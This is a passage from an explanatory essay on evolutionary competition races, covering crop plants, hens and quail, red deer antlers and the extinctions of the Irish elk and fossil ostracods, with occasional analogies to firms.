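The hump may also explain why the old trials disagree, since a trial with only a few varieties might sample just one side of it. The 1938 barleys would then lie on the rising side, where poor crops are also poor competitors, and the 1968 rices on the falling side.

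The 35 percent figure compares the best group of varieties with the most competitive group. It does not measure how much yield an average wheat field loses to competition, and the 35 varieties differed in many ways besides competitiveness. For firms, a similar hump-shaped relationship would mean that the best level of delegation for an industry need not be the lowest.

### What shorter cereals gained

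The most famous crops that compete less are the short-stemmed wheat and rice of the Green Revolution, the rise in harvests that began in the 1960s. The agronomist C. M. Donald argued in 1968 that the ideal crop plant is a weak competitor. For height, his reasoning is the same as in Dawkins's forest. Weiner calls the breeding of short cereals inadvertent group selection, because breeders who picked the highest-yielding stands were also picking plants that competed less.

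The dwarfing genes changed more than competition, however. *Plant Genetic Engineering* explains that they made the plants less likely to fall over, a common cause of lost grain, and allowed farmers to sow more densely. The genes also redirected growth from stem to grain, which is the saving that the theory of height races predicts. The increase in harvests combines all these effects, so it cannot be used to measure what the race for height had wasted.

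Zhu and Zhang therefore regard roots as a cleaner test than stems, since a smaller root system does not help keep a plant upright. Roots may also matter more in future. Montazeaud and colleagues point out that heavy fertiliser use makes crop plants compete mainly for light, and that using less fertiliser will shift the competition back below ground.

### The dispute over roots

A plant may overproduce roots because it inherits a large root system, as the Chinese landraces appear to, or because it grows extra roots in response to a neighbour. The dispute is about the second cause.

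Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001), in *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, grew soybeans in a greenhouse. Some plants had a container of soil to themselves. Others grew in pairs that shared twice the space and twice the nutrients, so the supply per plant was the same. The plants that shared soil produced 85 percent more root, while those that grew alone produced 30 percent more seed. Total mass did not differ. The sharing plants had apparently shifted growth from seeds to roots, as a model of root competition had predicted.

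Critics pointed out that a plant in a shared container can spread its roots through twice as much soil as a plant growing alone. Plants grow more root when they have more room, so the extra root might be a response to space. An experiment on peas that corrected for soil volume found that neighbours reduced root growth, but it could not keep nutrient concentrations equal.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower*, controlled both soil volume and nutrients. They put two plants in each pot and divided the soil in half. In some pots the divider was a plastic film that sealed the halves off from each other. In the rest it was a fine nylon mesh that stopped roots but let water and dissolved nutrients through. Every plant had 4.5 litres of soil and the same feed. Soybeans separated by mesh produced no more root and no less seed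 than those separated by film. Sunflowers grew less overall with mesh than with film, possibly because their roots release chemicals that slow the growth of other sunflowers.

The mesh also has a drawback, because nutrients seep through it slowly and each plant keeps most of its own supply. The models predict less overgrowth when plants share less. Gersani and colleagues let the roots intermingle, which is closer to what happens in a field. Chen and colleagues doubt that the mesh is the ideal design. They add that their soybean variety may differ from the earlier one, or that plants of a single variety may compete less when they grow next to relatives.

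Wheat gave a different result with the same kind of divider. Zhu, Weiner and colleagues grew a landrace and a modern variety in divided pots, at several densities. With one landrace plant in each half, the plants behind film had 33 percent more shoot and about 26 percent less root than the plants behind mesh. The modern variety responded the same way, but less strongly. The effect faded as the pots became more crowded, perhaps because the plants then had many neighbours on their own side of the divider. All the plants had the same volume of soil, so extra space cannot explain this result.

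When mesh separated a landrace from a modern plant, the landrace grew larger than it did behind film. The modern plant grew 46 percent more root but ended up about 12 percent smaller. Decades of breeding had reduced the modern plant's response to neighbours but had not eliminated it.

Results for other species are just as mixed. Chen and colleagues list oat, wild pansy and field mustard among the plants whose roots follow nutrients whether or not a neighbour is present. For pea and common bean, studies have reached opposite conclusions. Nord, Zhang and Lynch (2011) attributed the responses of bean roots to nutrient concentration rather than recognition of neighbours. The soybean figure of 85 percent is therefore a poor estimate of what root races waste in general. The contrast between old and modern wheats is firmer evidence, because it has appeared in both pots and fields and does not depend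 on plants detecting one another.

If plants compete less with their relatives, they could show restraint without a breeder selecting for it. Zhu and Zhang found that their modern wheat grew less root when more of its neighbours were of its own variety, and speculated that it could recognise them. But the landrace also left less water and fewer nutrients for its neighbours, which would have a similar effect. *Preferential helping to relatives* tested the idea for height in durum wheat and found that plants grown among relatives were no shorter than plants grown among strangers.

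### Raised plants that slowed down

To study how plants respond to neighbours above ground, Hisae Nagashima and Kouki Hikosaka grew *Chenopodium album*, a common weed, in pots packed closely together outdoors, then lifted some of the pots and lowered others. The lifted plants slowed their upward growth and ended up about level with their neighbours, according to Botany One's *Height growth regulation in a crowded stand*, even though keeping their head start could have brought them more light.

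Slowing down was probably to each plant's own advantage, though it looks like restraint. Once a plant has cleared the shade, growing taller may gain it little and put it at greater risk. Lifting also changed the thickness of the stems, which suggests that a plant has to trade height against stability. A plant that sticks out above a stand presumably catches more wind and needs a sturdier stem. Nagashima and Hikosaka (2012) later found, in *Not only light quality but also mechanical stimuli*, that plants match their neighbours' height by responding to both light quality and mechanical disturbance.

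The experiment supports Dawkins's version of the race, in which the best height depends on how tall the neighbours are.

### Hens selected by the cage

Egg producers often keep several hens in one cage, where the birds peck and sometimes kill each other. Producers usually dealt with this by trimming the hens' beaks. William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, tried selective breeding instead in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996). He housed hens with the same father together in one cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole, according to how the cage performed.

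In the second generation, 68 percent of the selected hens, which shared cages, died within a year. By the sixth generation, the figure had fallen to 8.8 percent. This was about the same as the 9.1 percent death rate among unselected hens that Muir kept in individual cages, where other birds couldn't reach them.

Annual egg production rose from 91 to 237 per hen. Most of the increase came from better survival. The average hen lived 348 days of the year instead of 169, roughly doubling the number of laying days, while the rate of laying rose by about a third. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation.

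The unselected hens lived alone, so those figures cannot rule out that conditions in the group cages also improved over the years. In a companion paper on behaviour, Craig and Muir (1996) used a fuller design, with selected, unselected and commercial hens in both single cages and cages of twelve. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) looks back on the research and reports that the group-selected hens had nearly perfect plumage and few deaths, while individually selected hens pecked each other heavily, laid fewer eggs and died more often.

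A more dramatic version of the story has spread widely. In the introduction to Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview with Muir, David Sloan Wilson describes a parallel experiment that bred from the most productive hen in each cage of nine. After several generations, Wilson writes, six hens in a cage were dead and the other three had plucked each other bare. But Muir explains in the same interview that breeders could not tell which hen in a shared cage had laid an egg, so companies that wanted individual records had to move their hens into single cages. The aggressive birds may therefore have come from commercial lines selected in single cages, where the records could not show a hen's effect on other hens. That would still be a failure of individual selection, but a different one from selecting the most aggressive hen in each cage.

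Speakers on management have since applied the story of the hens to offices. Muir told *Purdue Alumnus*, in "Down with the Pecking Order", that the comparison holds under some conditions, but he limits his conclusions to genetics because human culture evolves through learning.

### Why the hens had to be relatives

Muir's method worked partly because the hens in each cage were half-sisters. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel used Japanese quail, which also fight and sometimes eat one another, to test how much this mattered. They bred two lines, selecting both for weight at 43 days with the same statistical method and counting a bird that died as weighing nothing. In one line, the 16 birds in each cage had the same father, while in the other, no two birds in a cage did.

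Over 17 rounds of selection, the quail in family cages gained 1.30 grams per round and the quail in mixed cages gained 0.13 grams. Mortality was 6.6 percent in the family cages and 8.5 percent in the mixed cages. When a bully's victims are its half-siblings, its attacks lower its own family's record, so the breeder is less likely to choose birds that carry the same genes. In a mixed cage, the attacks lower other families' records instead.

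Biologists disagree about whether to call this group selection or kin selection, which explains helpful behaviour by its benefit to relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, kin selection can spread a trait that lowers its bearer's reproductive success by c and raises that of others by b if rb is greater than c, where r measures how closely they are related. For half-siblings r is a quarter, so restraint can spread without a breeder only if the others gain more than four times what the restrained animal gives up. Among strangers r is zero, so restraint cannot spread this way however much the others gain.

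Selecting whole families also increases inbreeding, because fewer families contribute to the next generation. Muir and colleagues estimated that a breeder could get nearly the best result by giving only 20 percent of the weight to the group's performance and the rest to the individual's.

### The breeder as enforcer

Restraint lasted in these experiments because people outside the contest chose which plants or animals would reproduce. A field of high-yielding dwarf wheat is not at an ESS, since a taller type could invade it. The dwarfs persist because breeders and farmers sow them again, regardless of how they would have fared in a mixture. Farmers also keep out other competitors, and Weiner expects that most crops would die out within a few generations if they had to reproduce in a field full of weeds. In the rice mixture of 1968, by contrast, each variety's share of the next generation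 depended on how well it had competed with the others, and the short varieties almost vanished.

Control over reproduction is not enough, because a breeder can select for the wrong trait. Weiner notes that breeders often screen individual plants that are competing with one another, especially in the early stages, and so risk choosing those that do best at their neighbours' expense. Wageningen University's *How knowledge of natural selection may help improve crop breeding and management* describes a review arguing that agriculture can itself cause or worsen such tragedies. Other breeders avoided the problem by luck. Muir says that maize breeders judged whole rows because single plants varied too much to give reliable figures, and that an egg company copied their method and got calmer hens.

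To protect its animals, a breeder also has to control which others they compete with. According to Muir, a pig-breeding company used group selection with great success, and the animals' welfare improved very quickly. New owners then dropped those lines because the pigs could not defend themselves on farms that mixed them with other breeds. A regulator would face a similar limit if the firms it restrained had to compete with firms it could not restrain.

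## Field studies of antlers and fighting in deer

During the rut, the autumn mating season, wild red deer stags roar, display and fight to hold harems of females, known as hinds. On the Scottish island of Rum, where biologists have monitored red deer intensively since the early 1970s, most stags never sire a calf and a few sire dozens, according to the Rum red deer study's *Evolution and Genetics*. Such unequal breeding success should favour heavy investment in weapons. Field studies confirm that stags invest heavily, but contradict parts of the popular story about how antlers help them.

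### A weapon that grows back every year

Antlers grow from pedicles, two permanent stumps of bone on the skull. Kierdorf and Kierdorf (2026), in *Views on Antlers Then and Now*, describe the annual cycle in deer from temperate regions. The antlers grow under a living skin called velvet for three and a half to five months, depending on the species. A steep rise in testosterone then hardens the bone and prompts the stag to rub off the velvet, leaving bare, dead bone. The antlers stay attached while his testosterone remains high. When it drops after the rut, cells in the pedicle dissolve the bone under each antler, and the antler falls off under its own weight or after a slight knock. Each new set tends to be larger than the last until the stag reaches his prime.

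Unlike a tree, which keeps its wood, a stag regrows his antlers every year. They make up 1 to 5 percent of his body weight, and some of their minerals come from his skeleton (*Concentration of Macroelements and Trace Elements in Farmed Fallow Deer Antlers*). In the moose simulation in *A Model to Predict Nutritional Requirements for Antler Growth in Moose*, antlers that reached 30 kilograms took up more than 60 grams of calcium a day for 40 days. Antler growth raised a bull's estimated energy needs by 13 to 20 percent, a range that depended on the model's assumptions because no experimental measurements existed. Females needed more energy for late pregnancy and milk production than bulls needed for antlers.

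Fighting also injures and kills deer. Clutton-Brock, Albon and colleagues (1979) reported in *The logical stag* that up to 6 percent of rutting red deer stags suffer a permanent injury each year. *The Functions of Antlers* (Clutton-Brock, 1982), a review, cites a moose population in Poland in which fights killed about 4 percent of the bulls each year. At that rate, a bull that took part in ten ruts would have about a one in three chance of dying in a fight.

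### Larger antlers among more rivals

A stag grows new antlers each year, so he could grow smaller ones when he has fewer rivals. Carranza, Pérez-Barbería and colleagues looked for this in *Social environment modulates investment in sex trait versus lifespan* (2020), using data on more than 4,000 male red deer from 56 populations in southern Spain. Because the populations were managed differently, some had many mature stags competing for hinds and others had few. Where competition was stronger, antlers were on average 3.6 centimetres longer in stags of the same age and body size. These stags' teeth were also more worn, probably because they ate more to support the extra growth. Deer cannot replace worn teeth, so Carranza and colleagues treat the wear as a sign of a shorter potential lifespan. They did not measure how long the stags would have lived.

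The populations might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment with captive deer. While their antlers were growing, some stags lived with other males and others lived as the only male among females. Those living with other males grew about 4 percent more antler than the lone males, after adjusting for the size of each stag's previous antlers. The experiment was small, and living with females may have had its own effect, but the result agrees with the one from the wild.

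The stags grew larger antlers because rivals were present, which is close to the definition of a race. But the difference was small, and the stags were not necessarily responding to the size of their rivals' antlers. As with trees grown in isolation, the comparison also misses any genetic effects of past competition.

### Elk with and without antlers

Frank's case for halving the antlers of every bull elk assumed that large antlers make it harder to escape from wolves. A critic in Slate objected that few predators would risk being injured by a bull's antlers. Evidence on this came from Yellowstone National Park, where the wildlife biologist Matt Metz helped to monitor wolves. In March 2005 he examined an elk that wolves had killed and found that it had already shed its antlers, although he had not yet seen a living bull without them. Metz describes this in *Wolves, bull elk, and the cost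 of shedding antlers*.

In the 2018 study that followed, Metz and colleagues first analysed 55 observed encounters between wolves and adult male elk in northern Yellowstone. Males there shed their antlers at different times over two to three months, starting in March, so for a time wolves can choose between males with antlers and males without. In the 37 encounters with groups of two or more males, the odds of an attack were almost ten times as high if at least one male had shed his antlers. In mixed groups, the wolves tended to target the males without antlers.

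This estimate is very imprecise. Its 85 percent confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 60.3, and the usual 95 percent interval would be wider. When the analysis included lone males, the odds were 3.6 times as high, with an interval from 1.2 to 11.7. One pack also accounted for 41 of the 55 encounters.

A larger dataset supports the finding. Metz and colleagues compared 216 males that wolves killed in March between 2004 and 2016 with 460 sightings of living males classified in surveys between 2005 and 2008. In both halves of the month, males without antlers made up a larger share of the kills than of the living population.

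Wolves usually pick out weak prey, but poor condition cannot explain their preference for males that had shed their antlers, because those males were in better condition. Among 139 killed males aged five or more, the odds of having shed roughly doubled with every additional 20 percentage points of fat in the thigh-bone marrow. Age might explain some of the preference. None of the killed males under five had shed, so a preference for older elk would look partly like a preference for elk without antlers.

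Shedding early also has an advantage, because the male can start growing his next set sooner. Metz and colleagues cite research showing that red deer stags that shed early grow heavier antlers and breed more successfully. Competition between bulls may therefore expose some of them to wolves through the weeks they spend without antlers rather than the burden of carrying them.

The study compared bulls with antlers to bulls without them. It did not compare antler sizes, so it cannot show whether a bull with antlers half the size would be safer, as Frank supposed. It does show that antlers have some value besides beating other males, which lowers the estimate of waste, as seed dispersal does for tall trees. But the protection from wolves may be partly positional. If wolves attack a neighbour without antlers instead of a bull with them, the second animal gains at the first one's expense, and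 the herd may lose nearly as many animals.

### Selection without change on Rum

Kruuk, Slate and colleagues (2002), in *Antler Size in Red Deer*, used nearly 30 years of records from Rum to test whether antlers get larger over the generations when stags with larger antlers sire more calves. Antlers did not get larger, although stags with larger antlers had more offspring over their lives, even after allowing for body size. An increase of one standard deviation in antler size went with an increase in breeding success of about 44 percent of the average. Antler size was also heritable, with genes accounting for about a third of the variation in antler weight.

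The standard formula for the response to selection multiplies these two figures. The result has to be halved because only males grow antlers, so selection acts on only one parent. That gives a predicted increase of about 0.07 standard deviations per generation, which would be easy to miss in thirty years because that covers only a few generations of deer. But Kruuk and colleagues had more direct evidence. They used the population's family tree to estimate each stag's breeding value, meaning the antler size his genes would tend to produce. Stags with higher breeding values showed no sign of siring more calves.

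The likely explanation is nutrition. A well-fed stag grows large antlers and also has the strength to win fights, so antlers and breeding success go together even if the antlers contribute little to that success. His sons don't inherit his diet along with his genes. Other research shows that early growth and food matter a lot. On Rum, males that are heavier at birth have more offspring over their lives (*Early determinants of lifetime reproductive success differ*). In feeding experiments cited in *Spatial variation in antler investment of Apennine red deer*, a rich diet over three generations raised the body weight of a line of stags from 180 kilograms to between 300 and 350, and the weight of their antlers from 6 kilograms to between 11 and 14.

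Another brake on selection may be that genes which benefit males can harm females. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution* reports some evidence of this on Rum. But these deer can evolve within a few decades. Since the 1980s they have been giving birth about three days earlier per decade, partly because of genetic change (climatechange.ie's *Red deer are evolving to give birth earlier in a warming climate*).

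The results from Rum therefore do not support the idea that antlers are still evolving to be larger, but they do not rule out an earlier race. Such a race could have ended at an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), where genes for still larger antlers would bring no net advantage. This is consistent with what Kruuk and colleagues found.

Data on companies could mislead in the same way as the raw figures from Rum. If profitable firms can afford more AI, profits and AI use will rise together even when the AI adds nothing to profits.

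### How stags avoid fights

When two stags confront each other during the rut, they usually roar and display their antlers, and sometimes walk side by side. If they differ in body and antler size, the smaller one generally leaves, while evenly matched stags are more likely to fight (Deer NZ's *Stags and antlers*). Roaring contests settle about half of the disputes that might otherwise become fights, according to research cited in *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*.

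Roaring works as a signal of fighting ability partly because it is tiring, so a weak stag cannot keep up a high rate. A stag's fighting ability changes during the rut as he loses condition, but his size does not visibly change. Clutton-Brock and Albon (1979), in *The Roaring of Red Deer and the Evolution of Honest Advertisement*, therefore expected rivals to judge each other by traits that change with condition, and found that stags appeared to do so.

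Roars also carry information about size. A larger stag has a longer vocal tract, which lowers the resonances of his roar. In *Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intra-sexual agonistic interactions*, Reby, McComb and colleagues played altered roars to stags, which paid more attention and roared back more when the resonances suggested a larger caller. Changing the pitch made no difference in a later experiment, *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency (F0)*. Stags can make themselves sound larger by pulling the larynx down towards the chest. But *Roaring High and Low* reports that the resonances still reflect body size in Scottish red deer when the vocal tract is fully extended, so rivals can tell which stag is larger even if every stag exaggerates.

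The purpose of the parallel walk is less clear. *Is the parallel walk between competing male fallow deer, Dama dama* (2003) found no evidence that the walk displays body size or antlers, or that it makes fights shorter or less risky. The eventual loser was more likely to start the walk, which often followed a bout of fighting. The walk may give a male time to decide whether to continue, or let him withdraw without losing rank. Male fallow deer also avoid many fights by settling most of their ranks without contact before the rut begins (*Low Frequency Groans Indicate Larger and More Dominant Fallow Deer (Dama dama)*).

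Stags show this restraint without an agreement or an enforcer because a stag benefits from leaving a fight he would probably lose. Clutton-Brock and colleagues found that stags fought most often and most intensely where they had most to gain. Assessing rivals leads to fewer injuries, but a stag still has to grow his antlers before the rut.

### Antlers as signals

Antlers might prevent fights. A stag can judge a rival's antlers at a glance, whereas a roaring contest may exhaust both animals. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that some signals are reliable because they burden the animal that produces them, and Alan Grafen later supported the idea with an ESS model. A strong animal can bear the burden of a large signal more easily than a weak one, so the signal's size reflects strength. If antlers work this way, the bone is partly useful, because it provides information that spares both stags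 an injury. Antler growth depends on nutrition, which fits this account, since a badly fed stag could not easily grow a large set.

Clutton-Brock was not convinced that stags use antlers in this way. Several studies had found that higher-ranking stags had heavier antlers, but antler size never explained more than half of the variation in rank. The most visible features, such as length, were generally not the ones most closely related to rank. None of the studies had separated the effect of antlers from that of body size. On Rum, stags did not consistently avoid rivals with larger antlers or lose to them. Antlers also stay the same size throughout the rut, while the stag weakens. Clutton-Brock concluded that fighting was the only function of antlers supported by compelling evidence, and thought that even the enormous antlers of the extinct Irish elk might have been effective weapons.

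Even if antlers are informative, a signal that takes less time and energy might rank the stags equally well. Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford argue in *The corruption of honest signalling* (1991) that animals often rely on such signals, because assessing a rival thoroughly takes time and energy for both sides. Many birds, for example, have patches of plumage that indicate status. *The dark-ventral-patch of male red deer, a sexual signal* reports that stags have a dark belly patch that is larger or darker in males that roar more and hold more hinds.

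A signal that takes less effort to produce is easier to fake. Dawkins and Guilford argue that cheats remain uncommon because rivals occasionally test one another, and that testing is more worthwhile when there are more cheats to expose. A system based on low-effort signals would therefore rank stags somewhat less reliably. Similarly, if every stag's antlers were half the size, the ranking would stay the same, but any stag that then grew slightly larger ones would look stronger than he was. Stags may put more effort into signalling than an accurate ranking requires, but have no stable way to put in less.

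Clutton-Brock describes an experiment that comes close to testing this. Suttie removed the antlers of every stag in an enclosed group, and their ranks did not change. In other experiments, individual red deer and reindeer that lost large parts of their antlers fought less well and changed rank. A stag that loses its antlers alone is at a disadvantage, but this group kept its order when every stag lost them, as Frank's argument predicts.

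However, the stags in the enclosure already knew one another. Dawkins and Guilford point out that animals can avoid new contests by remembering old ones, so the stags may have kept their ranks because they remembered earlier contests. Strangers without antlers might have had to fight. Rank in an enclosure is also not the same as breeding success in the rut.

### Mating without winning fights

Some males mate without defeating the strongest rivals, which biologists call an alternative mating tactic. For example, a stag might reach a hind while the harem holder is busy with another male. The risk of losing hinds this way gives a harem holder one reason to avoid open fights.

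Such matings limit investment in weapons because they reduce the reward for winning. If a quarter of all matings went to males regardless of their antlers, the value of each unit of advantage would fall by a quarter. The formula for tree height implies that the stable size of the antlers would also fall by a quarter. The loss from competition would fall by about 44 percent, because it depends on the square of the value of each unit of advantage.

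In red deer, unseen males probably sire only a small share of the calves. Earlier research cited in *The dark-ventral-patch of male red deer, a sexual signal* found that estimates of mating success from observed behaviour reliably indicated how many offspring males had, which would be unlikely if unseen males sired many calves. Young stags seem mostly to wait until they are older to breed. Hinds avoid mating with stags under five, probably because these stags cannot defend a harem. In Yellowstone, young male elk kept their antlers through March instead of shedding them early to get a head start on growing the next set.

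The naturalist Frank Fraser Darling suggested in 1937 that hummels, stags that never grow antlers, mated with more hinds in Scotland than antlered stags did. If he was right and the trait were simply inherited, hummels should have spread through the population. But estimates put them at only one in 100 to one in 300 Scottish stags.

Clutton-Brock found no study comparing the breeding success of hummels and antlered stags, and no definite evidence for Darling's claim. But the rarity of hummels does not prove that they breed badly, because stalkers shoot them selectively. A breeding experiment with the offspring of one hummel found no simple genetic cause for the missing antlers, and poor conditions early in life may stop them from growing. If so, hummels would stay rare however many calves they sired.

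## Fossil and laboratory evidence on whether such races cause extinction

Forests and red deer have survived their races, but biologists have long suspected that other species did not. J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of mathematical genetics, argued in *The Causes of Evolution* (1932) that competition within a species can favour traits that help individuals but are disastrous for the species. He suspected that enormous horns and spines had driven some of the animals that carried them to extinction. The biologist Julian Huxley likewise argued in *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942) that selection among members of a species often produces results that are useless or harmful to the species.

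### How a race could reduce a population to zero

Biologists use the term evolutionary suicide for cases in which selection among individuals favours a trait until the population dies out. Rankin and colleagues give the laboratory example of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. Its cells cooperate to form a structure that releases spores, and some cells have to build the parts that make no spores. Cheating strains skip this work and make more spores, so they spread. Once too few builders remain, the structure fails and the population dies out.

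But these bacteria died out because they contributed too little, not because they competed too hard. Rankin and colleagues also list organisms that waste resources on conflict. The only collapse among these is theoretical, predicted for fish in which selection favours large males despite their lower fertility. In the other cases, including trees, the population survives.

A race can drive a population to extinction only if competing harder remains worthwhile as the population shrinks. Often it doesn't, because an organism with fewer rivals gains less by beating them. For example, some bacteria make less rival-killing toxin when few other bacteria are around.

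The formula for tree height can illustrate the difference. Suppose that s, the value of each metre of advantage, is 0.2 and that c is 0.01. If s never changes, the trees grow to 20 metres, each has a net return of −1, and the stand dies out. Suppose instead that s is proportional to the number of trees, so that it falls as the stand shrinks, and that the number of trees depends on their net return. The population then stops shrinking at half the size it would have without competition. At that size, s is 0.1, the trees are 10 metres tall, and each has a net return of 0.5.

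The harm must also affect whatever limits the population's growth. In deer this is usually the number of females, because a few stags can father all the calves, so a herd can lose many stags to fighting and still produce as many young. In some lizards, competing males harass females so much that the number of females falls. Males can also pass the harm to their daughters. Males of the flour beetle *Gnatocerus cornutus* fight with enlarged mandibles, which females lack, but *On weapons allometry and the form of sexual selection* reports that the daughters of males with larger mandibles lay fewer eggs.

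Even then, the population survives if the trait can shrink quickly enough when conditions worsen. All these requirements together are hard to meet, so a race may rarely cause extinction by itself. But it could still leave a species less able to withstand a change in climate or a stronger competitor. This weaker claim is easier to test, because it predicts only that species with more intense races die out sooner.

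### The Irish elk

The most famous supposed victim of such a race is the Irish elk, *Megaloceros giganteus*. It was a giant deer, closely related to the fallow deer, and lived from Ireland to Siberia. Males stood two metres tall at the shoulder and had antlers up to three and a half metres wide, according to Askham and Hendry's *The Irish elk*.

In the late 1800s, many scientists believed in orthogenesis, the theory that evolution moves in a straight line that natural selection cannot divert. As the science writer Carl Zimmer recounts in *The Allure of Big Antlers* (2008), they thought the Irish elk's antlers had kept growing long after they stopped being useful, until stags got stuck in thickets and the species died out. Huxley rejected orthogenesis and suggested in 1932 that antlers become disproportionately large as deer become larger, so selection for large bodies had given the Irish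 elk oversized antlers as a side effect.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould tested this idea in 1974 by measuring 79 Irish elk and comparing the species with 18 species of true deer, the branch of the deer family that includes red and fallow deer. He concluded that the Irish elk's antlers were about as large as expected for a deer of its size. The moose was the exception because its antlers were small for its size.

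Gould's data on the other species came largely from hunters' trophy records, and he compared the largest reported antlers rather than typical ones. Tsuboi, Kopperud and colleagues (2024), in *Antler Allometry, the Irish Elk and Gould Revisited*, measured 568 museum specimens from 57 species and subspecies. Irish elk antlers had an average volume of 25.5 litres, about twice that of the largest moose in the sample, although the skulls were only about 7 percent longer. Contrary to Gould's result, the antlers were larger than expected for a true deer, but they fitted the pattern across the whole deer family. Tsuboi and colleagues also found that antler size had often evolved independently of body size, so a large deer need not have huge antlers.

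None of this shows whether the antlers caused the extinction. Growing antlers of normal size for a large deer could still have required more food than the animal could find in a bad climate.

Moen, Pastor and Cohen (1999) examined that possibility in *Antler growth and extinction of Irish elk*. They simulated the daily energy and mineral needs of an Irish elk growing 40-kilogram antlers and a moose of the same body weight growing 30-kilogram ones. The Irish elk's antlers took up more than 60 grams of calcium a day for about 60 days. Both animals also drew minerals from their bones. At the worst point, the moose had used 39 percent of the calcium its skeleton could spare. The Irish elk had used 81 percent when the simulation included the shorter growing season of the Younger Dryas, a cold period that began about 13,000 years ago. It also entered the rut with a fifth to a quarter of its spare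 phosphorus still missing, which could have made its bones more likely to break in fights.

Summers in Ireland may have cooled by as much as 12°C during the Younger Dryas, and tundra replaced much of the taller vegetation. Moen and colleagues suggest that competition for mates then favoured large antlers while the poorer food favoured small ones, and that the stags' antlers could not shrink quickly enough.

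The weak point in this argument is that antlers can shrink quickly. As Zimmer describes, Cedric O'Driscoll Worman and Tristan Kimbrell pointed out in 2008 that deer antlers respond readily to food. The antlers of overcrowded red deer can lose almost a third of their weight without any genetic change. If Irish elk had responded to hunger in the same way, their antlers would have shrunk to the size of a moose's or smaller. In Moen and colleagues' own simulations, the largest antlers that the animal could grow fell from an average of 46 kilograms at the highest energy intake to 36 at the lowest. Bones and antlers from the Younger Dryas are in fact smaller than earlier ones. A general shortage would have shrunk all the antlers at once, so no stag need have lost rank, as in Frank's argument about elk.

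Worman and Kimbrell thought the food shortage did more damage through its effect on females. The Irish elk's long legs suggest that it escaped predators by running, so calves had to be large and ready to run soon after birth. Females need a lot of food to carry and nurse such calves. Red deer on islands without predators evolved to half their mainland size, but Irish elk could not shrink like this if small calves were easy prey. Females had no antlers, so on this account the extinction had little to do with the race between males.

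But there probably was a real race. The mineral crystals in the antlers are arranged in a way that suggests the males fought, according to research that Moen and colleagues cite, although some researchers had argued that the antlers were too large for fighting and served only for display. In *Head to head*, Klinkhamer, Woodley and colleagues (2019) tested the idea that the males fought by using finite-element analysis, which engineers use to calculate the stresses in a structure. Adrian Lister, a palaeobiologist at London's Natural History Museum and a member of the team, told Smithsonian magazine in *Biggest. Antlers. Ever. Meet the Irish Elk* that rivals would lock the lower parts of their antlers together, then push and twist.

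The dates of the last Irish elk also count against the antlers as the main cause. Lister and Anthony Stuart, who published new radiocarbon evidence in 2019, found that the species disappeared from Ireland, Britain and most of Europe around 12,000 years ago but survived in Russia for about another 4,000 years. *New Holocene refugia of giant deer (Megaloceros giganteus Blum.) in Siberia* reports that the last refuge shrank to the area just east of the Urals between about 7,900 and 7,600 years ago. Contamination can make old bones look younger than they are, as *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* warns, but the late Siberian dates come from several sites.

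In the west, giant deer died out as cold destroyed their food, while in Russia they probably died out as a warmer climate turned open country into dense forest. They had existed for about 400,000 years by then. Many large mammals without antlers, such as woolly mammoths, also died out in the same broad period. *Mitochondrial Genomes of Giant Deers Suggest their Late Survival in Central Europe* adds growing competition with red deer and reindeer as a possible factor. Hunting may also have killed the last herds, though nobody has proved this.

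Climate and the loss of suitable vegetation therefore have the most support as the main cause. Worman and Kimbrell's account of how this reduced the population is more convincing than the account based on stags' antlers, because births depend on well-fed females. However, it rests on comparisons with living deer, not on fossil evidence of starving females. The antlers may still have made matters worse. Askham and Hendry point out that a stag with such antlers would have caught them on branches when walking through dense forest, so the spread of forest in Russia would have taken more habitat from it than from a deer with smaller antlers.

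### Male investment in fossil ostracods

Finding out whether races generally raise the risk of extinction requires comparing species. *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods* (Martins, Puckett and colleagues, 2018) compared 93 species of ostracods, tiny crustaceans whose two-part shells fossilise well. In the group studied, males have longer shells than females, to make room for the organs that pump and deliver sperm. These organs can take up as much as a third of the body (Martins, Hunt and colleagues, 2017, *Correlation between investment in sexual traits and valve sexual dimorphism*). A large difference in shell length between the sexes therefore suggests that males put a lot into reproduction.

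The fossils came from rocks in eastern Mississippi that formed over about 17.5 million years, ending just before the mass extinction that killed the large dinosaurs. The researchers adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate survival from repeated sightings of marked animals, treating each layer of rock as a survey. A species found in an earlier layer and a later one must have been alive in between, even if it is missing from the layers between them. These gaps show how often a survey misses a living species. Without this correction, a rare species might seem to have died out earlier than it did.

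Martins and colleagues fitted 576 statistical models to the data. Those in which extinction depended on the difference between the sexes received 99.3 percent of the total support. For species with the highest male investment, the predicted extinction rate was 0.64 per million years, which means about a 47 percent chance of dying out within a million years. For those with the lowest, the rate was 0.06 and the chance about 6 percent.

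Widespread species survived longer, and extinction rates differed between families, but neither fact explained the pattern. Fossils from central Alabama gave similar results. But the study is a comparison rather than an experiment, so some unmeasured trait might have both increased male investment and made species vulnerable. For 24 of the 93 species, there were too few fossils to measure the difference between the sexes, so the study used averages from related species.

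These males probably competed through their sperm rather than by fighting or displaying, since a male's share of the offspring can depend on how much sperm he delivers compared with his rivals. Martins and colleagues suggest that this competition took resources away from survival. It may also have harmed females, or reduced the population's genetic variety by limiting how many males fathered young.

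Lineages could also reduce their investment. Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods*, found that species with high male investment were less common after the mass extinction than before it. Most of the shift came from evolution within surviving groups, rather than from the loss of the groups that invested most. However, species with very low male investment also became less common.

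### Competition and inbreeding in flour beetles

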